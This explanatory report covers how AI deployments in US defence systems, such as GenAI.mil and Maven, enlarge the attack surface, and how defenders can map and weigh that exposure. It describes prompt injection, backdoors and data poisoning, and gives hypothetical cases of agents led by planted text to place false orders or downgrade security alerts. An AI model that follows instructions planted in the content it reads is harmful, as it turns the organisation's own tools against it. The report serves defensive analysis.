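# Attack surface growth and the cost of defending AI models in military and government systems

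## AI models in defence and what an attack surface is

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of points where an attacker can put something in, take something out or change how the system behaves. Every AI model that a defence force or government agency deploys adds to this surface, because the model brings its own data, software, suppliers and connections. Defenders then have to work out what the model has added, who might exploit it, and how to protect it with the staff and money they have. Most of the public evidence on this work comes from the United States, whose Department of Defense (DOD) opened commercial AI models to its whole workforce in December 2025.

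### Models, weights and training

The US Department of Defense (DOD) uses "AI" to mean machines performing tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. This definition appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

In practice, the systems that matter here are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. A computer sets the weights through training. It runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. After enough rounds, the outputs become useful. When the model is in use, which engineers call inference, the weights normally stay fixed, and the computer uses them to calculate an answer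 from a new input, such as a photograph or a question.

A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Engineers cannot read the weights as they would source code to find out what the model will do, so bad training examples can have effects that surface only much later.

### Image models, language models and agents

An image or sensor model labels objects, such as vehicles or ships, in photographs, video or radar returns. DOD's best-known example is Maven, which dates from 2017. According to GAO, Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, which helps commands locate them and alerts analysts to unusual activity in near real time. GAO also examined automatic target recognition, which uses the same kind of model.

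A large language model is trained on text and produces text, and often code or commands, in response to input. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes the output of such systems as "convincing but not always correct". Many of these systems use retrieval, which means fetching documents or web pages and adding them to the model's input. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives the example of Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that draws on a curated collection of approved Army guidance to tell Army recruiters which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it.

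The War Department (2025), as the Trump administration calls DOD, launched Google's Gemini for Government with a promise that grounding its answers in Google Search would reduce false ones. Grounding may well improve accuracy, but it also means that text from the open web can enter the model's input, and DOD has no way to vet some of the people who wrote it.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. It might query a database, send a message or change a setting, and each action requires a privilege, which is permission to read, change or run something. According to Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. He gave these figures at an industry event, MeriTalk reported.

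According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Army Cyber Command is building a workforce of AI agents to run, defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that a human remained in the loop for all this work. The command is deciding task by task what an agent may do alone, and it expects to let agents do more alone as they prove reliable. An agent's privileges are therefore likely to grow after it enters service.

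Real products mix these types. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) mentions that Claude, a language model from Anthropic, was already running on classified networks inside the contractor Palantir's Maven toolkit. A defender who treats Maven only as an image model will overlook the language model.

### Attack surface, vulnerability and risk

An attack path is a route from a point the attacker can reach to an effect the attacker wants. The attack surface is the set of possible starting points. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. Risk combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do.

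If a chatbot answers from a folder of documents, the folder is part of its attack surface, because the contents end up in the model's input. If any visitor can edit the folder without review, that is a vulnerability. A new deployment can therefore enlarge the attack surface without adding any known flaw, and a software patch can remove a flaw without shrinking the surface. The risk depends on who would want to edit the folder and on the harm a wrong answer could do, which is much greater when the chatbot tells a convoy which road is clear of mines than when it tells a recruit which waiver to use.

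The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes security requirements for DOD's information systems, sorts vulnerabilities into three categories by consequence. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) puts a flaw in Category I if exploiting it would directly and immediately cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, meaning that secrets leak, the service stops, or someone alters the data. Category II flaws could lead to such a loss, and Category III flaws weaken the measures against it. The categories do not account for the likelihood of an attack, which a risk assessment also needs.

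Language models are somewhat hard to rate on such a scale because the severity of a weakness depends largely on the system around the model. Suppose a model can be made to follow a stranger's instructions. In a chatbot with no tools, the result may be a bad answer, which a careful reader might catch. If the same model can delete records, the weakness looks much more like Category I.

The main attacks on AI models have settled names:

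- Data poisoning plants material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- An evasion attack alters an object or input so that a working model misreads it.
- Prompt injection places text in a language model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction.
- Model extraction builds a copy of a model by sending it many queries and learning from the answers.
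- Theft of weights is quicker where the attacker can manage it, because the thief simply takes the file.

A system can also reveal valuable information without any of these. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, who sells security products to governments for Broadcom. A logistics unit gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply information, equipment readiness data and deployment information, all properly protected. Someone then asks which units will probably struggle over the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained. Lee has a product to sell, but his reasoning is sound. The information an attacker can extract from a system may be more sensitive than anything the staff entered.

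### Classified and unclassified networks

The US government classifies information at three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Department of Defense (DoD) runs separate networks for different levels of sensitivity. DoD's *DISN Connection Process Guide* lists NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified traffic and SIPRNet for secret traffic. A third network, JWICS, carries top-secret material. An "air-gapped" network is one that is physically isolated from unsecured networks such as the public internet, according to Electronic Design (2023).

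An air gap removes the attacker's easiest approach, a direct connection from outside, but it protects less against what staff deliberately carry across. The developer of a commercial model trains it elsewhere, largely on publicly available data, before staff load the weights onto a secret network, and any backdoor in the weights would come with them. Staff also have to bring in documents and software updates, and each transfer is part of the attack surface.

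Most commercial AI reaches the military through cloud services. DOD uses Impact Levels to rank these services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold.

| Impact Level | Information covered |
|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that needs no special control |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information: sensitive, but below the threshold for classification |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems |
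| 6 | Classified information up to secret |
| 7 | The most highly classified systems (a semi-official term) |

The numbering has gaps because DISA dropped levels 1 and 3 from an earlier six-level scheme, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. Breaking Defense describes level 7 as semi-official. DISA's guide stops at secret, and other DOD policies apply above that. Levels 4 and 5 connect through NIPRNet, and level 6 through SIPRNet. Moving up to level 6 also requires a large physical change, because every site holding such data must provide dedicated cloud infrastructure, according to Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, a vendor's blog post.

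An Impact Level covers where information is stored and what controls surround it, not how a model will behave when a web page in its input contains instructions from an adversary. At the launch of Gemini for Government, the War Department announced that the tools were certified for level 5, "making them secure for operational use". However, a service can meet every requirement for storing sensitive data and still run a model that an outsider can mislead.

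### Deployment since December 2025

The largest deployment for which figures are public is GenAI.mil, a DOD web portal that gives staff access to commercial language models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with only Gemini. Federal Times reported that anyone with a common access card, the department's identity card, could log in. That includes contractors as well as troops and civilian employees.

Roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI before the second Trump administration took office, according to James Mazol, deputy under secretary for research and engineering, who is quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Five months after the portal opened, the total had passed 1.3 million, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. By July 2026 there were about 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom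 agents, according to Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

The September figures conflict. On 22 September Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day. The next day Stanley put usage at up to 2 million people a week, in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, and the headline of Graham (2026) is *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Weekly users cannot outnumber the people who have ever logged in. Mazol's total matches the one Stanley gave at the end of June, which suggests that Mazol was repeating an old number, though the two offices may count differently. About 1.7 million is the more cautious figure to use.

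The agent count is even less reliable. Stanley gave "more than 100,000" at the end of June, but the War Department had already claimed "hundreds of thousands" in May. The word "agent" also covers a wide range of tools. Vincent reported that some staff use the portal to build small helpers for chores such as travel forms, which have little in common with an agent that defends a network. The published totals don't show how many of the 100,000 have permission to change or run something, which a defender would want to know.

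On 31 August 2026 the department added two more products, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. According to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, ChatGPT Mil supports document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, while Grok for Government offers persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" that store a team's knowledge. An attacker could plant text in a stored file or playbook, and a later user's session could then load it into the model's input.

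DOD's use of AI extends beyond language-model portals. Officials in Stanley's office told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. A use case is a specific scenario in which the department employs AI, so the count shows the range of uses but gives little idea of their size. Maven alone has more than 100,000 users, according to Harper's September reporting.

Commercial models are also moving onto classified networks. In May 2026 DOD announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX to deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were already under contract and others were still settling details. The department gave no dates, and it is unclear how far the work has progressed. Edwards wrote in July that the companies' products were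 already operating at those levels through GenAI.mil. But in September Mazol said the department was "going to" reach secret and top-secret networks, as well as special access programmes, which restrict information even among people with the right clearance. Mazol's account deserves more weight because it is later and comes directly from an official.

Anthropic is missing from the list. Vincent recounts that it had wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, that DOD designated it a supply-chain risk, and that a federal judge called the designation "illegal and baseless" in August. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, concluded that relying on any one partner is irresponsible. Using several suppliers makes sense as a guard against losing one, but it also gives attackers more possible ways in, since eight companies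 have eight sets of staff, code and subcontractors.

All of these figures count people, tools and contracts, and a higher count does not necessarily mean proportionally more danger. A thousand more users of a chatbot with no tools may matter less than one agent with administrator privileges. The figures also leave out the labour of defence, and GAO already finds workforce challenges in the department's office that oversees AI. An assessment needs to establish how much each deployment adds for an attacker and what it takes to defend.

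## Mapping what a new AI system adds to the attack surface

To find out how much a deployment adds for an attacker, a defender can map the new system in five steps, ideally before anyone switches it on:

1. List the components: data, model, serving software, retrieval sources, tools, users, suppliers and update channels.
2. Mark the components that an outsider can influence.
3. Write down each component's privileges.
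4. Trace the paths from each point of outside influence to an effect that would do harm.
5. Map the old system in the same way and compare the two.

In a hypothetical example, an army depot uses a language-model agent to order spare parts. The agent reads parts suppliers' emails and web catalogues, as well as fault reports from a contractor's mechanics. It can search the stock database, send email, place orders and change maintenance records.

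### Listing the components

The model is usually a small part of what a new AI system adds to the attack surface. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) divide the AI-specific parts of a system into learned models, data, software infrastructure, the run-time environment and hardware. Both work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and they stress that the AI is only one component of a larger system of sensors, storage and ordinary software. Engineers often compress a model to run on a small device, for example by storing each weight less precisely, and this step is easy to overlook. Smith and Ingram cite research in which the compression itself triggered hidden behaviour, so the mapping should cover the compression step and whoever carries it out.

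Suppliers can provide much of this information in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a record of the components in a piece of software. In 2026 the G7 countries agreed on the minimum contents of an SBOM for AI. SecurityWeek lists its seven groups of entries: metadata, models, performance indicators, infrastructure, security properties, system-level properties and dataset properties. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) intends these to supplement the entries for ordinary software, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its foreign partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The AI list will probably change as the technology does, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

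A supplier can't know which mailboxes and databases the depot will connect to the model after delivery. The depot has to add those itself. A partial list for its agent might look like this:

| Component | Who outside the depot can influence it | Privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its developer, and anyone who tampers with the file or the training data | Calls any of the four tools |
| Serving software, which loads the model and passes it requests | The vendor, and the authors of the code libraries it uses | Reads every request and answer |
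| Supplier emails | Anyone who knows the address | None |
| Web catalogues | Suppliers, and anyone who breaks into their sites | None |
| Fault reports | The contractor's mechanics | None |
| Stock database | Nobody directly | None |
| Tools | Their vendors | Search stock, send email, place orders, change maintenance records |
| Depot staff | Anyone who can deceive them | Give the agent tasks |
| Update channel | The vendor | Replaces the model or the software |

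The emails have no privileges of their own. They matter because the model reads them, and the model can call all four tools.

On GenAI.mil, almost anyone may be making these connections. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced a tool for all 3 million personnel to build agents without writing code. The agents can take in various data sources, and their makers can share them with a team, so a colleague may use an agent without knowing what it reads. Staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, a Pentagon official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). At an hour per agent, mapping them all would take one person about 50 working years. A more realistic approach is to group agents with the same sources and tools and map each group once, which requires a central record of what every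 agent connects to.

### What an outsider can influence

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) calls the product of the marking step an "adversarial influence map". The map shows how an attacker can reach the part of a system where a model affects what happens. It includes direct pathways, in which the attacker interacts with the AI component itself, such as by typing into a public chatbot, and indirect pathways, in which the attacker leaves content that the component later reads. For example, someone who alters a supplier's web catalogue can reach the depot's agent indirectly, without an account at the depot.

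Each entry on the map should specify which attacker could use that pathway. Allahbakhsh and colleagues give several examples. A member of the public may be able to submit prompts, upload files or write a page that the system retrieves. An insider can edit a knowledge base or the labels on training data, and an attacker in the supply chain can alter datasets, plug-ins or code that the system depends on. Someone near a sensor can change the objects, lighting or sound around it. A pathway belongs on the map only if the attacker could feasibly use it. For example, someone who has broken into where the depot stores the model's weights could feasibly change them, but someone who can only send email could not.

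The main illustration is an assistant in a security operations centre, the office that watches a network for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts and recommends how seriously to take them. An attacker with no login leaves text in something the assistant will read during an investigation, such as a web page or a filename. If the assistant treats the text as an instruction, it may downgrade a serious alert. A penetration test, in which authorised testers try to break in, could miss this problem if it looked only for stolen passwords or server break-ins, because the attack involves neither.

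The illustration is a thought experiment, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues give no results from a live system. Their definition of a penetration is still useful for mapping because it rules out ordinary mistakes. A wrong answer counts only if an attacker could feasibly cause it and it defeats one of the system's objectives. They therefore put two steps before the influence map: writing down those objectives and identifying the model behaviour that affects each one. One objective for the depot might be that it never pays for parts nobody requested.

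Marking usually takes more than one pass. Suppose the depot's agent copies a line from a fault report into a maintenance record. The record is internal, but it now contains an outsider's words, and if the agent reads it later, those words go back into the model's input. The defender should therefore mark any component that an already marked component can write to, and repeat until no new marks appear.

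Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, class tool output as untrusted, along with user input and outside content. A web search tool therefore appears on the map twice, as something the model can call and as a source of untrusted text. They also record how long each kind of influence lasts. Text in a prompt may last for one session, while text planted in an agent's memory or document index can stay there and affect later users.

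### Tracing and counting paths

Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw attack paths as a graph. Each arrow leads from one stage to the next and is labeled with the technique the attacker would use and the condition that has to hold. At the depot, one path runs from a supplier's email to the model's input, then to a call to the ordering tool, and then to a false order. It works only if the email gets through the mail filter, the model follows instructions in text that it should treat as information, and the tool accepts the order without anyone's approval. The graph helps the defender find places to break the path. For example, requiring a person to approve each order adds a check to every path that ends in an order.

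The simplest way to count paths is to pair every untrusted source with every tool. The supply agent has 3 untrusted sources and 4 tools, so it has 3 × 4 = 12 paths. Suppose the depot also has a transport agent that reads haulage firms' messages and public traffic notices, and can look up vehicles, book a lorry and message a driver. It has 2 untrusted sources and 3 tools, so it has 6 paths. The two agents have 18 paths in total if they are kept separate.

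If each agent can pass content to the other, text from any of the 5 sources may reach any of the 7 tools, which makes 5 × 7 = 35 paths. Connecting the agents therefore adds 17 paths without adding a source or tool. A haulage firm's message might now lead to a change in a maintenance record. If content could pass only from the supply agent to the transport agent, the total would be 27, because text from the supply agent's 3 sources could also reach the transport agent's 3 tools. One-way connections are worth considering where the work allows them.

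Connecting *n* identical agents so that all of them can exchange content multiplies their combined paths by *n*. Ten agents like the supply agent have 120 paths when kept apart and 30 × 40 = 1,200 when connected.

The count covers possible paths, so going from 18 to 35 does not make an attack nearly twice as likely. Some of the 35 may be useless to an attacker, such as a path from a traffic notice to a harmless stock search, and a control may already block others. To calculate the probability of an attack along a path, the defender would need an estimate for every condition on it, including how often the model follows instructions in planted text. The count also leaves out the harm each path could cause, which differs greatly between a tool that searches a database and one that spends money.

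### The attack surface metric

Researchers faced the same problem with conventional software. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing the security of a system's versions by counting attack opportunities instead of bugs. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) then weighted these opportunities in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*. Manadhata and Wing (2011) published the approach in a software engineering journal as *An Attack Surface Metric*.

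The metric covers three kinds of resource that an attacker can use to send data into a system or get data out:

- Methods are pieces of the program that receive data from outside or send it out.
- Channels are the connections that the system opens, such as a network port.
- Data items are stored objects that both the system and the attacker can reach, such as files.

The analyst scores every resource by dividing the damage an attacker could do with it by the effort of gaining access to it:

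contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

For a method, damage potential depends on its privilege, because an attacker who takes over a method gains whatever privilege it runs with. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on the type. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire. The attack surface is then a set of three totals:

attack surface = (sum over methods, sum over channels, sum over data items)

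Manadhata and colleagues compared two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, by counting the points at which each program's methods take in or send out data. They weighted each point by the privilege it ran with, divided by the effort needed to reach it. Courier had 56 points that ran with full administrator privilege (weight 5) and that anyone could reach without logging in (effort 1), and these contribute 56 × 5 = 280. Another 31 had the same privilege but required a login (effort 3), and contribute about 52. The last 142 ran with an ordinary user's privilege (weight 3) and also required a login, so they contribute 142. The sum is about 474. They report 522, which does not follow from their inputs, but Courier's total is higher than Cyrus's 384 either way.

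| | Courier | Cyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 474 (printed as 522) | 384 |
| Channels | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Data items | 72.1 | 66.5 |

Cyrus does better on methods and data items and Courier on channels, so an administrator has to decide which kind of exposure matters most.

Manadhata and colleagues intend such scores for comparing similar systems, and they note that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. The scores also depend on weights, which are a matter of judgment. When they compared two file-transfer servers with 107 and 109 entry and exit points, changing the weights reversed the ranking. Of 20 system administrators they surveyed, 70% agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource. They had not yet checked the scores against real attacks.

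The metric only partly carries over to an AI agent. It rates each resource by its own privilege and access rights, but an email to the depot has no privilege and still may lead to an order. The analyst would have to combine the effort of getting text into the mailbox with the damage from spending the depot's money. A data item's type is also a poor guide to its danger. Manadhata and colleagues rated a file above a registry entry (a stored Windows setting) because a file can contain executable code, but plain text can be enough to make a language model act.

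The larger gap is that no list of connections can capture how a model's behaviour depends on its input. Two models with the same sources, tools and permissions get the same score, even if one follows planted instructions far more often. Likewise, a camera adds the same amount to the score whether the image model behind it is easy or hard to fool.

Experiments suggest that these differences are substantial. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four language models in two agent designs, with 500 attack cases for each model in each design. The attacks succeeded about 91% of the time on average when the agent decided what to do one step at a time, and about 79% when it wrote a plan first. The researchers crafted the attacks carefully, so these rates probably overstate an ordinary attacker's success. The comparison is still useful because the gap came from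 a change in the agent's design, which a count of entry points would miss.

Another weakness is that an agent's exposure changes as it works. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) addresses this by defining the attack surface at each step of a task as the number of medium-risk and high-risk tools the agent can see then. A second version weights the tools by risk, because a plain count treats transferring funds and updating a calendar event as equally serious. A system could score zero by hiding every tool, so the paper also measures how often the agent can see the tool it needs next. This newer measure suits agents better than the older one, but it counts tools, not sources, so a defender would still need the influence map to know whether an outsider can reach the agent.

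### Shared weaknesses

Path counts treat each system separately, but systems often depend on the same parts. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromise in a year. If compromises are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9999^100,000, or about 99.995%. The expected number is 10, and about 99.8% of years would have 20 or fewer, so a response team could plan for them.

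Now suppose that the agents share a model, and that the 1 in 10,000 chance is of a flaw in that model that exposes them all. The average is still 10 compromised agents a year, but almost every year would pass without a compromise, and in the rare exception all 100,000 agents would be compromised at once. A team sized for 10 incidents a year would be no use. The average doesn't show this difference, so a defender should also ask how many systems one failure could affect.

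The figures are assumptions, but the scale is realistic. The 103,000 agents that Breaking Defense reported all came from one Gemini tool. A flaw in Gemini would not necessarily harm all of them, because some may read nothing that an outsider can influence and others may only draft text. Defenders can use the influence map to find the agents that need attention first, which are those that both read outside content and can change something.

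ChatGPT and Grok have since joined Gemini on the portal, which gives some protection because a flaw peculiar to one developer's model should not affect the others. But language models also share weaknesses. All four models in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* were vulnerable to misuse of their privileges, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues cite work in which hostile prompts written for one model also worked on others. An attack that works on one of the portal's three models may therefore work on the others too.

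AI systems can share software and credentials as well as models. In late 2022, according to Smith and Ingram, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a software library that many AI developers use. A common installation tool gave the public package priority by default, so it fetched the attackers' version, which collected usernames and files from the machines it reached. Developers working on different models could all have installed it. Similarly, if several agents use one secret key, anyone who steals it can impersonate all of them.

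Sharing a component also helps the defender, because one repair can protect every system that uses it. A patch to a central model service takes effect for all its agents, whereas 100,000 separately maintained tools would need 100,000 patches, and some owners would never install them. The map should therefore record how many other systems rely on each component and who can repair it.

### Whether every deployment enlarges the surface

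Cody (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* that "every new AI capability creates another thing that has to be defended." He argues that rapid adoption brings more users, credentials, stored projects and software connections, and so more openings for a foreign attacker. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance similarly warn, in guidance published by ASD’s ACSC in Australia, that every component of an agentic AI system widens the attack surface.

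A deployment adds to the attack surface, but it may also let the organisation remove part of it. Suppose the depot's agent replaces an old ordering website that contractors reached over the internet with shared passwords. The agent adds 12 new paths, and closing the website removes every path through it. But organisations often keep an old system running in case the new one fails, and they have to defend both until they shut the old one down.

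In conventional software, a newer product can be less exposed than an older one. The Sasser worm exploited a flaw in an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and Manadhata and colleagues report that the worm did not affect that version.

The comparison should include the people who did the work before. A clerk who reads suppliers' emails and places orders can fall for a false invoice, so an attacker could already cause a bad order by email before an AI agent took over the job. The agent may still be more dangerous because it works faster and text that fools one copy will probably fool every copy, whereas clerks differ and can ask a colleague about a strange request.

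A shared platform could in principle reduce a department's total attack surface. If staff had been using many separate AI tools, each with its own supplier, login and stored files, moving staff to one platform would leave fewer places to attack.

For GenAI.mil, the available figures suggest that replacement explains only a small part of the growth. Even if all 80,000 earlier generative AI users that Mazol counted had moved to the portal, they would make up less than 5% of its 1.7 million users. The true share could be higher, because his count may leave out staff who used commercial chatbots without permission. User totals also don't show how many tools DOD has switched off since the portal opened, which would help settle the question. On present evidence, the portal has most likely enlarged DOD's attack surface.

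A new AI system enlarges an organisation's attack surface whenever it adds a point that an attacker can reach and the organisation removes nothing comparable. It does not necessarily add much risk, since a chatbot with no tools adds an entry point but little danger. An agent that installs security patches adds more entry points and dangerous privileges, but it could lower the organisation's overall risk if it closes old flaws faster than staff did. That would also depend on how well the organisation limits what the agent can do.

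Risk can also rise when the attack surface shrinks, or change when the surface stays the same. Merging 50 separate tools into one platform may reduce the number of entry points but put all 50 tools' data behind a single login. If the depot replaces its agent's model with a new version and keeps every connection as it was, the map stays the same, but the new model may be easier or harder to mislead.

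## Identifying the attackers a system will face

No single attacker will try every point on a system's attack surface. To decide what to protect first, a defender can match attackers to the system with four questions:

1. What do they want?
2. What can they reach?
3. What can they spend?
4. How long can they wait?

Judging an attacker by money, motive or access alone can be misleading. A foreign intelligence service has plenty of money but probably doesn't care which army recruits need a waiver. A mechanic with a grudge may have no budget and still do serious damage, because he can already write the fault reports that the depot's AI agent reads.

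### Criminals, persistent threats and states

Criminals mostly want money. They steal or encrypt an organisation's data and demand payment, or they sell the data or access to the network. They tend to pick whichever victim is easiest to reach over the internet, and to move on if a break-in takes too long. An AI system gives them more to sell, such as saved conversations and the keys that let an agent use its tools.

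Criminals who break into a system may sell their access to a state. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) treats cybercrime as a national security threat in its own right and as direct support for state activity. A defender who finds signs of a criminal break-in therefore can't assume that the access stayed with criminals.

An advanced persistent threat is a skilled group, usually backed by a state, that breaks into a chosen target and stays hidden for a long time. Many of these groups spy, and some prepare sabotage by keeping hidden access to a system so that they can disrupt it later, for example at the start of a war. They can wait much longer than most criminals. According to RAND, a US research organisation, most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years.

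*La industria de defensa, bajo asedio digital* (El Español, 2026) summarises a review by Google's researchers of two years of operations against the defence industry. Russian groups concentrate on companies connected with the war in Ukraine, especially drone makers. China accounts for the largest volume of activity and often enters through devices at the edge of a network. Iran and North Korea use fake job offers and remote work. Someone hired under a false identity gets a login from the employer and doesn't need to break in.

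Besides hacking, a state using all its means can bribe or blackmail an employee, get its own agent hired, or pressure a supplier that does business on its territory. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. In a war, an army can also capture a drone carrying the model and take it apart, or set out decoys where the drone's camera will see them.

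Advanced persistent threats and state attackers overlap, because the first category is defined by how attackers operate and the second by who sponsors them. Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group run by the Russian state, belongs to both. An army that picks up a crashed drone is a state attacker but not a persistent threat. Some groups have no clear sponsor, such as Paper Werewolf, which in late 2025 sent decoy documents, apparently written by AI, to Russian companies that work on air defence and military electronics. The Straits Times' *Russian defense firms targeted by hackers using AI, other tactics* reports that Nicole Fishbein of Intezer, the security firm that discovered the campaign, called it an open question whether the hackers were working with a particular state. Defenders can often see how intruders behave long before anyone establishes who sponsors them, so it makes sense to plan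 around the behaviour.

### RAND's five attacker classes

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* offers a framework for the questions about money and time, sorting hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the five classes in full.

| Class | Comparable staff | Time | Budget (up to) | Starting position | Typical attackers |
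|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access (insiders already have access) | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
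| OC4 | 100 people, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations |

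The classes describe operations, so one state can appear in several. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. If each used its full budget, 100 of these would cost $1 billion, the same as one OC5 operation. A defence ministry should therefore expect routine OC4 attempts, but an OC5 attempt is likely only if a state values the target above nearly everything else it could attack.

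The budgets are a rough guide. A state that has already built its tools pays only to use them again, so an attack may cost it much less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND's experts also rated the chance that a single operation succeeds, and repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. If each attempt had a 5% chance, 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once.

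Insiders fit the scale badly. RAND places them in OC3 because a robust defence against them takes about as much investment as a defence against a crime syndicate, but an insider usually has less money and skill than a syndicate and far more access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project (Zhang, 2026), instead proposes rating attackers separately on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Separate ratings would better describe an attacker who is strong in some respects and weak in others. They would also be harder to compare quickly, and a defender would still have to assess what the attacker wants and can already access.

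Later work has kept RAND's attacker classes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework from weights to the research ideas behind AI models and left the five definitions unchanged. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for withstanding OC5 operations, starting with requirements for things that take years to plan, such as buildings and hardware. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker.

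Because the 2024 report is about stealing weights, it leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection. Its descriptions of each class's staff, time and money are still useful for assessing these attacks, but its ratings of what each class can do don't apply to them. An attacker with an OC1 budget can easily afford to send the depot's agent a misleading email.

### Ordinary intrusion and mathematical attacks

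Much academic research on AI security is about mathematical attacks, such as calculating the smallest change to a photograph that will make a model mislabel it. Smith and Ingram argue that ordinary cyber attacks are often more practical for an attacker who has access to the AI system.

The most precise mathematical attacks require full knowledge of the model, including its weights. An intruder who can copy the weights may be able to do something easier, such as altering the model's file, slowing the system down or flooding its users with false alarms. The intruder's aim is new, because the target is the model's output, but any network defender would recognize the methods.

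Expert opinion gives this some support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists on how attackers might steal an AI developer's research ideas. The specialists rated several routes as feasible for every class of attacker, even the least capable (OC1). These included exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deceived staff, former employees and tampered software libraries. All depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The study concerned AI companies, so it is only suggestive evidence about military networks with stricter controls.

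There are also documented civilian cases. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024, more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. Loading one of the files could run an attacker's code on the user's computer, and the attack required no mathematics. Malicious models were still appearing on the site a year later.

The argument is much weaker where access is hard to get. An outsider may need months and an expensive operation to enter an isolated secret network. By contrast, an enemy can try to deceive a drone's model without entering any network, by controlling what its camera sees. Prompt injection further complicates the comparison because it can work without an intrusion or advanced mathematics. RAND's experts largely agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain.

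Defenders of a networked assistant should probably secure passwords, settings and suppliers before they address exotic attacks on the model. That order doesn't suit a sensor that operates where the enemy can see it.

### How AI changes attackers' means

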